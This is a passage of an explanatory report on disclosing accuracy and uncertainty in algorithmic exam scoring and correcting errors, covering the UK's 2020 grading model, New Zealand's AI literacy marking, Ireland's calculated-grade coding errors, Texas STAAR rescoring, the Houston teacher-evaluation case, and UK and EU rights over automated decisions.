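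Everyone saw the same model predictions, so only the published figure could explain differences between the groups. To measure trust, Yin and colleagues counted how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Before the feedback, people switched more often if they had read a figure of 90 or 95 per cent. The published figure explained about 6 per cent of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4 per cent after it. Offering some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

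In a second experiment, 757 people read that the model was 60 or 90 per cent accurate, then saw it get either 55 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates right. People who had read the higher figure still trusted the model more if it got all 20 right, but the figure had no detectable effect if it got only 55 per cent right.

People were sensible to ignore the claim of 90 per cent accuracy after seeing accuracy of 55 per cent. If errors are independent, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right, compared with about 40 per cent for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time.

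Yin and colleagues ran a third experiment with 1,042 people, this time using published accuracy figures of 50 and 90 per cent. People trusted the model more when it performed better, whichever figure they had read. The published figure also affected their trust, even after the model performed poorly. The researchers suspect this effect was easier to detect because the gap between the two figures was wider than before.

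Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. This changed how accurate people believed the model to be, but its published and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions and how much they said they trusted it. A pupil who is told how uncertain one mark is may therefore still judge the software mainly by its overall record.

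Students see their own score, perhaps a few friends' scores, and whatever the press reports, but no feedback screen. Before any error is visible, people have little besides the exam body's published accuracy figure to judge the algorithm by, so a misleadingly high figure could lead them to trust it more than they should. None of these experiments tested what happens when people who have read an accurate figure then see one absurd score that somebody else picked out.

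### Adding a range to a number

Officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit that a number is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third explained in words that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows trust across all three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

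| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small fall in trust in the number when it was given with a range could have been due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, the fall was clearer but still small, at 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for a verbal warning. Ranges had no detectable effect on trust in the source, while verbal warnings reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations.

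For the fifth experiment, the BBC showed readers of its news website different versions of a real article on unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9 per cent, some read that it was "an estimated 3.9%", and others saw the figure with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. The respondents had chosen to take part and already thought highly of the statisticians.

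The results favour giving a range, such as "between 11 and 15", over warning that a mark might be a little too high or too low. The word "estimated" does little, because people in the experiments hardly registered it as a sign of uncertainty. An exam body should also say whether a range is wide or narrow for that kind of test. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

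Admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the experiments. An exam body that publishes ranges can reasonably hope to lose little trust, but these experiments provide no evidence that doing so will increase it.

A pupil who learns that a grade is uncertain also learns that they might have received a different one, whereas hardly anyone learns this from a national unemployment estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study personal outcomes such as a health risk, and that uncertainty might cause strong emotions in other circumstances. A pupil who fails with 11 marks and reads that many examiners would have given 12 would be a much harder test of their findings.

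### When less trust is the right result

Van der Bles and colleagues argue that if people had never considered that a number might be uncertain, it is reasonable for them to trust it less when they find out. The same applies to marks. A pupil who assumed that any examiner would pass their essay should have less confidence in the pass after learning that one in six would fail it.

Choosing disclosures only by how much trust they produce would therefore be a mistake. Based on Kizilcec's results, an authority that did so would explain the procedure but hide the conflicting grades, which are the best evidence a student could have that something had gone wrong.

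A better test of a disclosure is whether it helps people tell right scores from wrong ones. Suppose that 85 of 100 pupils have the right score and 15 have the wrong one. Before the disclosure, 77 pupils with the right score and 13 with the wrong score accept their results. Afterwards, 75 and 5 do. Acceptance has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, but eight more pupils now question a wrong score and two more question a right one.

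Kizilcec, and van der Bles and colleagues, measured how much people trusted a grade or number, not whether they had become better at recognising a wrong one. An exam body can use these results to judge what reaction to expect, but not to decide which disclosure is best for the people who receive the scores.

An authority may also have reason not to tell everyone how uncertain their score is. A test needs a pass mark, and pupils on either side of it will often have overlapping score ranges. If the authority publishes those ranges, some pupils who fail will ask why others with nearly the same range passed. Keeping the ranges private avoids the question, but the pass mark is just as arbitrary for those pupils.

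### The statistics regulator's review

The Office for Statistics Regulation published its review of the 2020 grades in 2021, after meeting the four exam regulators and reading public documents. It decided not to judge whether any regulator had done well or badly. It credited all four with honesty and integrity, and thought a model was always going to find it extremely difficult to win public confidence in the circumstances.

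The review found that the exam regulators had been very confident that a model could predict a single grade for each student in each course, keep national standards steady and avoid disadvantaging any group. The reviewers thought the regulators did not fully communicate the models' limits or the uncertainty in the results. More public discussion of both, and of appeals as a way to deal with them, might have helped.

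The exam regulators explained their plans through consultations and videos, among other things, but they did not publish the full method until results day. They had little time, did not want to make students anxious, and worried that early publication would affect the grades teachers submitted. The last concern was reasonable while teachers were still deciding on grades, since a school that knew the formula could have tried to exploit it. But schools in England had to submit their grades by mid-June, so this concern does not explain why the regulators waited until results day in August.

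Late publication also gave experts less chance to criticize the method. The regulators consulted specialists in exams and education, but the reviewers found limited agreement among professional statisticians about the method. They thought that challenge from a wider range of experts might have led to more agreement.

Before results day, the regulators checked the results mainly in aggregate. They did little human review of individual grades and expected appeals to deal with any problems. After results day, the press concentrated on students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. The review called this focus predictable and recommended exploring such cases as part of quality assurance.

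In England, the model had lowered about 25,000 A-level grades by two or more. Checking them all would have been a large but feasible job. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 2,100 hours, or a week's work for just over 50 people. The harder problem is that there were no exam papers to check. Checkers could have found students whose earlier results were far better than their school's record, but they could not have discovered what those students would have achieved in the exams.

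Some regulators also tested whether the public would accept the approach, but they asked mainly about how grades would be calculated and not about how the calculation would affect individuals. Someone might agree that it's fair to use schools' past results to keep standards consistent, but still object to a particular student dropping from an A to a C because of those results.

The reviewers also noticed that few people know exam boards use statistics every year to help set grade boundaries, so many may have thought in 2020 that a machine was replacing a system based only on human judgement. An exam body that explains its ordinary methods in years without controversy would make a new method look less strange, though it might also start arguments about the old ones.

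The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, a short account of the review, reports 40 lessons for people who develop models. They include being open about a model's aims and limits, testing its acceptability with all the groups it affects, and being clear about when and on what grounds people can appeal. Ministers and others who commission models should also consider whether a model is the right approach.

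These lessons are a diagnosis of one episode. All four UK nations used similar models in the same summer and failed to win public confidence, so comparing them cannot show which change would have made the difference. Earlier publication might have led officials to fix the worst problems, or it might only have brought the protests forward to July. Earlier protests could still have been useful, because universities would not yet have been filling their places.

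### Transparency records and Ofqual's position on AI marking

In November 2021, the UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. It became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The requirement also covers some other public bodies, mainly those that provide public services or deal directly with the public. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and to tools that interact directly with people.

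Each record begins with a short description of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. A longer part covers who is responsible, how the tool fits into the decision, what data it uses, how well it performs and what the risks are. A well-completed record could therefore contain the first three statements in the fictional exam authority's table, but not how uncertain an individual pupil's mark was. The record goes on a government website, not on the results slip, so a pupil would also have to know that it existed.

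Ofqual is a government department, so a model like the one it designed in 2020 would probably need a record under the standard today. The main exam boards in England are not government bodies, and the standard does not oblige them to publish anything.

In April 2024, Ofqual announced that using AI as the sole marker of students' work did not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. It was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how students got their marks. This position limits how exam boards may use AI, but it doesn't settle what they should tell students if software assists an examiner or checks the examiner's marks.

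### AI marking in New Zealand

New Zealand already uses AI to mark a national writing assessment that counts towards its main school qualification. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), which runs the assessment, announced its plans in advance. In October, RNZ (2024) reported that NZQA was testing software on 35,000 pieces of writing and would use it from May 2025 if the trial succeeded. Shortly before the first live use, 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) quoted NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, calling it "AI doing the first sweep of marking". He said the agreement rate in the trial was 80 per cent, the same as if people had done the marking.

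Over 55,000 students took the assessment that May. Klinkum (2025), in *Embracing AI in student assessments*, credited the software with getting results to them three and a half weeks earlier than the year before. NZQA released some details only because people asked for them. One official information requester asked which model it was using, how it had trained it and how accurate it was. In another release, NZQA said that the software's accuracy falls near the pass boundary, and that people had marked the work of 20,128 students, over 36 per cent of the total.

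NZQA's public web page, *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, now explains to students and parents why the authority uses AI and how people check the results. It gives headline accuracy figures and links to four outside reviews of the current model. Two, by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER), compare the software's scores with human ones. The other two are technical, including ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), which is on NZQA's website although its pages are still marked "Commercial in Confidence".

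The latest NZCER review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), found the software fit for continued use. Students write two pieces, and each gets a score from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. The table compares the software's scores with those of human markers in May 2026.

| Agreement with human markers | Result | On NZQA's web page |
|---|---:|---|
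| Same score for one element, out of 4 | 79.6% | Yes |
| Element scores no more than one point apart | 99.8% | Yes |
| Same total for one piece of writing, out of 16 | 40.1% | No |
| Totals no more than one point apart | 84.5% | Yes |

The figure missing from the web page is the least flattering, though anyone can find it in the full review. It doesn't contradict the others. If the software matches the human score on each element 79.6 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will match all four with a probability of

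0.796⁴ ≈ 0.40.

The close fit is partly luck, because errors on different elements can cancel out or occur together. Two human markers might also give different totals quite often, so 40.1 per cent does not by itself show that the software is worse than a second person. But someone who reads "80 per cent agreement" could easily assume it refers to students' results. The web page also does not report how often software and human markers would disagree about whether a student passed, which is probably what most students want to know.

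Dong and Darr warn that their figures do not describe the software's performance on all responses. Their data came from scripts that NZQA had selected for human marking, mainly because the software had low confidence or the score was near the pass mark. The web page repeats the figures without this warning. The omission may make the software look worse than it is, since many of the selected scripts were difficult to mark. The reviewers suggest adding a random sample of about 500 to 1,000 scripts. With 1,000, NZQA could estimate the rate of exact agreement on totals to within about three percentage points.

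The full review also contains evidence that could lower a careful reader's trust. According to the web page, the software scores students equitably across gender, ethnicity and socio-economic indicators. Dong and Darr found no substantial differences between groups in how well the software agreed with people. But they also published 20 comparisons of average scores by ethnicity and socio-economic group, and in every one the gap was slightly wider under the software than under human markers, which disadvantaged the lower-scoring group. The largest increase was 0.055 points, from 0.221 to 0.276. The same students appear in several comparisons, and the differences are small enough for NZQA's summary to be defensible, but a reader could still fairly ask why the software's gap was wider in all 20.

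NZQA can truthfully tell students that people check many of the scores. Under the approach that Dong and Darr reviewed, people mark about 16,500 scripts, or 30 per cent:

- About 5,500 are scripts that the software flags because of low confidence or a safety concern.
- Up to 1,000 have very low or very high scores.
- About 10,000 are near the pass mark.

The markers do not see the software's scores. Because agreement near the pass mark is high, the reviewers suggest either marking fewer of those scripts or having people review the software's score instead of marking blind. The second option could save time, but NZQA could then no longer tell students that an examiner also marked their writing, since that implies an independent judgement. It would have to say that an examiner reviewed the software's score.

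NZCER (2026) identified six unusual scripts for investigation in its first review. NZQA investigated them and added safeguards intended to send similar scripts to people. Publishing this shows outsiders that the software can fail on particular scripts.

NZQA uses the software's low-confidence flag to decide which scripts people should mark. It has disclosed a good deal about the software and its average errors, but its web page doesn't give students an estimate of how uncertain their own results are. A student who narrowly fails can't tell from the page how likely another marker would have been to pass the same work.

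## How institutions correct errors after the scores are out

Accuracy figures and explanations do little for a student who already has a wrong score. Somebody has to find the mistake, work out who else it affected and replace the scores, often after universities have filled their places or schools have put pupils into classes.

A full correction has six steps and can fail at any of them:

1. Detect the error. Complaints reveal only some errors, and routine checks can miss a rare fault.
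2. Decide whether the error is isolated. Staff look for the cause, then search for every score it affected. If they only fix the score that somebody complained about, the rest stay wrong.
3. Notify people. An early announcement leaves everyone worrying about their own score, while a late one can look like a cover-up and costs people time they needed to act.
4. Rescore the work. Staff need the original work or data, and a reviewer who can see the first score may simply repeat it.
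5. Explain what happened. A phrase such as "technical issue" gives outsiders no way to judge whether the fault could return.
6. Compensate people for missed opportunities. A corrected grade does not reopen a course that is already full.

In Massachusetts, the testing contractor had rescored about 1,400 essays before most families saw a score. Ireland found its mistake only after students had received their grades and started university.

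### Ireland's coding errors

Ireland replaced its school-leaving exams in 2020 with calculated grades, which combined teachers' estimates with a statistical adjustment. Students received their grades on 7 September. The model relied partly on how each class had done in the Junior Cycle exams, which students usually take at about 15. For each student, the code should have used Irish, English, maths and the two best other subjects, but it used the two weakest instead of the two best. It also counted a civics course that it should have ignored.

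Polymetrika, the contractor responsible for the code, found the first mistake. The government announced both mistakes on 30 September, about a week after learning of the problem. The Department of Education and Skills' *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* estimated that about 6,500 students would receive higher grades, with the exact number to be confirmed by further checks.

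The department hired ETS, an American testing organisation, to review the corrected code. According to the Irish Examiner's *Further errors discovered with Leaving Cert code during review*, ETS confirmed that the two corrections worked but found a third mistake in the same section. This mistake affected students who had not taken all three core subjects, mainly those with special educational needs. The code should have used a national average in place of the missing subject, but it used the student's next best subject. Without the outside review, the department might have announced a correction that still contained an error.

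On 3 October, the Department of Education and Skills gave the final figures in a second statement. It was raising 6,870 grades for 6,100 students, at 614 of the 741 schools and other centres. Students received a text message whether or not their grades had changed. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that 5,408 students went up by one grade band in one subject, 621 in two subjects and 71 in three or more.

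No student had to complain for this to happen, and complaints would probably not have exposed the fault. The affected schools had an average of about 11 wrongly lowered grades each, all only one band too low, so a disappointed student would have had no reason to suspect the code. Once Polymetrika had found the cause, the department could correct the code and rerun the calculation for everyone.

The department corrected only the grades that were too low. The Journal quoted the minister as saying that students whose grades were too high would "not be affected in any way". AACRAO's *Leaving Cert grades error*, a summary by an association of university registrars, adds that a comparable number of students were thought to be due a lower grade. If so, about half of the wrong grades were never corrected. The errors had roughly cancelled out in the national results, but raising 6,870 grades without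 lowering any left those results too high. It also left some students competing for university places against others whose grades were too generous. Lowering grades a month later would have been harsh, so the department had a good reason to accept less accurate national results.

Compensating students was harder than recalculating their grades because the university term had begun. Colleges made almost 500 new offers, according to one newspaper headline. On 14 October, a member of the Irish parliament asked the education minister how many affected students had sought another course and how many had deferred (Oireachtas, 2020). Those numbers would measure the harm better than the number of grades affected, since many of the 6,100 students would have taken the same course anyway.

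### Rescoring on request in Texas

Texas depends much more on people asking for a rescore. Since December 2023, software has scored most written answers in the state's STAAR tests. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, also sends at least a quarter of the answers to human scorers. A parent or school district can ask for a rescore, which is always done by a person and cannot lower the original score. Each request that does not improve the score costs $50, according to the agency's *Reporting Events*.

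*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Dallas alone says it sent in more than 4,600 answers in 2024, so that year's statewide figure may count something different from the district's own records. The table combines Menchaca's 2026 figures with 2025 figures from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

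| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Share that rose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% |
| Texas, 2025 (reviews still under way) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| Thomas Jefferson High School, Dallas, 2025 | 59 | 37% |
| Dallas third-graders, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |

At Thomas Jefferson, seven students who had failed in English passed after rescoring. One of them could stay in a sports period with the basketball team, and another had room for an advanced class. Rescored results arrive weeks after the school year ends, so some students spend part of the summer thinking they have failed.

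The fee makes access to corrections unequal, because a student's chance of getting one depends partly on whether the district is willing to spend the money. Thomas Jefferson's principal thought it unlikely that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50, but the district took the risk for them. At $50 for each unsuccessful request, Dallas would have owed about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. The same calculation for the whole state in 2026 gives about $2.6 million, or $192 for each score that rose.

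Successful requests can also damage trust, because each one makes an error visible. Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said that the results had "an impact on trust in the system", and Alpine's superintendent said they undermined trust in the initial scores. Both had chosen to challenge scores, so their comments are weak evidence of what Texans in general think. Elizalde wanted automated scoring changed, not abolished, so that families could have more confidence in it.

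In nearly 40 per cent of the Dallas third-grade cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring. Ordinary disagreement between markers is unlikely to explain such large and frequent changes, so the agency needed to look for a common fault. It could have done this by rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays that nobody had questioned. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, the agency says that if its software does not match human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the software and rescores all the affected answers.

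### Corrections that nobody has to request

Texas has since started to rescore some essays automatically. A state law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* that it would start with the December 2025 tests. A person rescores the essay whenever the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. The agency also sent districts a one-off comparison of the original and new essay scores for that round (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

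Automatic rescoring just below the pass mark helps students whose parents and districts would never have asked for a rescore, and it concentrates on cases where a point matters. But it can miss the worst errors. Suppose a student deserves a total one point above the pass mark, and the software scores the essay four points too low. The student's total is then three points below the pass mark, too far away for an automatic rescore, although an error of only two points would have led to one.

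In 2026, the agency's own annual review raised more scores than requests did. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students gained credit through the review, compared with about 13,300 scores that rose on request. Subject experts had reviewed very short typed answers and accepted some that did not fit the original rules, such as "ferst" where the correct answer was "first". The automated essay scorer had marked none of these answers. Nine schools and five districts received higher official ratings without having to appeal.

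Under the agency's rules, the final reports used for school ratings leave out corrections made after a set period, so a school's total can stay wrong even after a student's score is fixed. Districts can also challenge their scores. After Arlington's district did so, 38 of its schools received higher scores in December 2025, and some moved up a full rating grade.

### Why success rates do not measure errors

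The share of review requests that succeed depends on which scores people challenge. Suppose an exercise issues 100,000 scores, of which 5,000 are too low, 5,000 are too high and 90,000 are right. Suppose also that nobody challenges a score that is too high, and that reviewers always find the correct score. If schools choose carefully, they might challenge 40 per cent of the low scores and 2 per cent of the right ones, which is 2,000 + 1,800 = 3,800 requests. The 2,000 challenges to low scores succeed, giving a success rate of 53 per cent. The table compares this with two other cases.

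| Scores that are wrong | How schools choose | Requests | Requests that succeed | Scores changed, out of all scores |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | Carefully | 3,800 | 53% | 2% |
| 10% | Broadly | 22,000 | 18% | 4% |
| 5% | Carefully | 2,900 | 34% | 1% |

In the second case, schools challenge 80 per cent of the scores that are too low and 20 per cent of the correct ones. The success rate drops to 18 per cent, although the scoring has just as many errors as in the first case. In the third case, the scoring has half as many errors, yet requests succeed nearly twice as often as in the second. None of the percentages in the last two columns equals the true error rate.

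The fall in Texas from 28 to 21 per cent is poor evidence that scoring improved, because requests tripled and districts may have been less selective in making them. For the same reason, Dallas's figures don't show that a third of all its scores were too low. The agency stresses that under 0.5 per cent of open-ended reading answers changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!. This figure leaves out wrong scores that nobody challenged, as does the small share of grades that change after reviews in England.

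Even sensible scoring would produce some successful requests for rescoring. If scores cannot fall, and a second marker would score 20 per cent of essays higher, 20 per cent lower and the rest the same, 20 per cent of randomly chosen requests will succeed. This is close to the statewide rate for 2026, although districts did not choose essays at random.

Nor do the figures show that the software did worse than people. In 2026, software had given 58 per cent of the scores that rose and people had given 42 per cent. But people score only about a quarter of the answers. For each answer scored, human scores were therefore about twice as likely to rise on request:

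(42 / 25) / (58 / 75) ≈ 2.2.

This does not prove that human markers were less accurate, because the software passes them the answers that are difficult for it to score, and districts may have challenged more of the human scores. A random sample would be a much better test. With 2,000 essays and a true error rate of 10 per cent, the estimate would usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the true rate. The agency would also need several independent markers for each essay, so that the score treated as correct did not depend on one person's opinion.

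### Getting the evidence to challenge a score

In August 2024, five Texas school districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings that relied partly on automated scores, and 28 more joined. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the case in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

The state called testing experts who defended the scoring in detail. The districts relied on administrators who described surprising results, such as an eight-point fall in fifth-grade science. The court ruled that such doubts were not evidence of unreliability, because some strange results were bound to appear among more than 100 million answers. It also pointed out that a successful rescore shows that a person and the software disagreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

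That reasoning is sound for a few hand-picked odd results but weaker for a large, consistent pattern. The third-grade figures from 2025 came out after the ruling, so the judges could not consider them. The districts had also asked for data on rescoring requests and essay scores, which an expert might have searched for a pattern. A dissenting judge would have given the districts more time to seek evidence. The majority considered the request far too broad and held that the state was immune from the suit unless its commissioner had acted unlawfully.

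Teachers in Houston had more success when they argued that they could not check their scores. According to Education Week (2017), value-added scores counted for a significant part of their evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with an algorithm it kept secret even from the district. Courthouse News reports that the district had set a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

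The Houston teachers' union sued the school district in 2014, claiming that it had denied teachers a fair procedure by not giving them the data and method behind their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let this claim go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected right to the job must explain its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any errors in them. The Houston teachers could not do that without the data and method. The judge did not find that any score was wrong, and he rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims.

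Houston had also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score even if it found a mistake. Value-added scores depend on comparisons between teachers, so correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and might have changed everyone else's score. Texas, by contrast, can rescore one essay without affecting the scores of others. An institution whose scores depend on each other needs to plan and fund a possible rerun before it publishes any results.

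The case was settled before trial in October 2017, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on their value-added scores as long as the teachers could not verify those scores. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, Houston also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss evaluation, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The settlement did not give teachers a way to correct a wrong score.

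### The appeals planned in England

Under England's 2020 plan for appeals, students could not appeal directly to the exam boards, and nobody could appeal against a teacher's ranking. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong information, or if an exam board had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake. None of these grounds would have helped a student whose grade followed correctly from the model.

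A week before A-level results day, Ofqual explained that schools could also argue that their past results were a poor guide to this year's students. Its examples included a single-sex school that had started to admit both sexes, and unusually able students who did not fit their school's past results. A strong student at a historically weak school might therefore have had a case, but only the school could make it. Most students had no general right to argue that they deserved a higher grade than the model gave them.

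There were no exam papers to mark again, so a school appealing a grade would have needed other evidence, such as earlier results, and exam boards would have had to judge it while universities were filling their places. If schools had challenged one in ten of the roughly 281,000 A-level grades the model had lowered, and each case had taken an hour, 100 people working 40 hours a week would have needed about seven weeks. Appeals could have dealt with a few exceptional cases, but Ofqual could not reasonably have expected them to correct most of the model's mistakes in time. England's full reversal made the appeals plan irrelevant for most students.

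### Reviewers who repeat the first score

A right to human review does little to correct errors if the reviewer agrees with the software by habit. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which participants diagnosed faults using an automated system that worked well at first and then gave wrong advice. All the participants checked its advice less thoroughly than they should have, and some of those who checked least followed the wrong advice.

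Those participants were operating a technical system rather than reviewing essays, but a reviewer who has watched software give sensible scores all week similarly has little reason to expect the next one to be absurd. Adensamer and colleagues add that organisations often expect staff to work faster once they have such software, while still holding them responsible for the decisions. They also point out that staff do not always defer to the software, and in some workplaces avoid it as far as they can.

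Reviewers who defer to the existing score can leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose 300 of 1,000 challenged scores are wrong, and a reviewer who reads the work properly corrects 80 per cent of the wrong scores. If reviewers read the work properly in every case, they correct 240. If they confirm the existing score without a proper reading in three-quarters of cases, they correct 60. The institution could then announce that reviewers had upheld 94 per cent of the challenged scores, and the public might wrongly take this as proof that the scores were accurate.

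An institution can test whether the first score influences its reviewers by hiding it from a random half of them. If that half changes many more scores than the other half, the first score may be influencing the reviewers who see it, but independent markers also naturally disagree. The institution should therefore add some work whose correct score a group of experts has already settled. It could attach a wrong score to this work and count how often reviewers notice. Exam boards already test their examiners in much the same way.

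### Apologies, explanations and adjustable forecasts

In most experiments on repairing trust, a robot or piece of software makes a mistake and then apologises. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied the mistake. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denial worked worst, and the other three had similar effects after repeated mistakes.

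What an apology blames can also affect how much trust it restores. In *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) gave 193 people an AI adviser for an investment game. After bad advice, an adviser that seemed human regained more trust when it blamed itself, while one that seemed like a machine regained more when it blamed outside causes. This doesn't show that an exam body should blame circumstances for its software's errors, because participants were judging the adviser and not an institution that had chosen to use it.

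Explaining an algorithm's errors can make people trust it more than they should. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students searched pictures for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated detector. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation made them trust the detector and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An institution that explains an error should therefore also publish evidence that it has fixed the cause. Ireland did this by releasing the ETS report along with the minister's expression of regret, but nobody appears to have measured whether either restored any trust.

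Giving people some control over an algorithm can also make them more willing to use it. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' results in a maths test, using either a statistical model or their own judgment. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In another experiment, people chose the model almost as often with a limit of two percentiles as with a limit of ten. People who could adjust the model's forecasts also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model.

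These results apply most directly to examiners and REF panel members. An appeal gives students much less control than Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants. A small adjustment can also satisfy the person making it without correcting a serious error. If software gives zero to an essay that deserves six points and the examiner may add only two, the student still loses four.

### Legal rights in the UK and the EU

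UK law gives people a right to human intervention in automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them and involve no meaningful human participation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules, with effect from 5 February 2026. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask a human to intervene, but this does not guarantee them a completely fresh mark.

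Whether a grade counts as an automated decision depends largely on what counts as meaningful human involvement. In 2020, Ofqual told the Information Commissioner that its model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board officials had taken part. But in large classes, no person decided whether a particular student deserved the grade. Under the new law, organisations judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the law does not specify how carefully a reviewer must read an essay.

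In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people similar rights since 25 May 2018. Organisations may fully automate such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises it. The EU's Court of Justice has since made these rights harder to avoid. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. This could matter where an official routinely approves the software's recommendations. In February 2025, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

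The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision. High-risk systems include those that evaluate students' learning or employees' performance. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone the main requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from the postponed requirements, so it is debatable whether people can already use it.

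These laws fit research assessment less well than they fit exams. A REF score describes an article, and the money goes to a university, so an author might struggle to show that the score affected them significantly enough. The author would also have to know that software had produced the score, but authors never see their scores.
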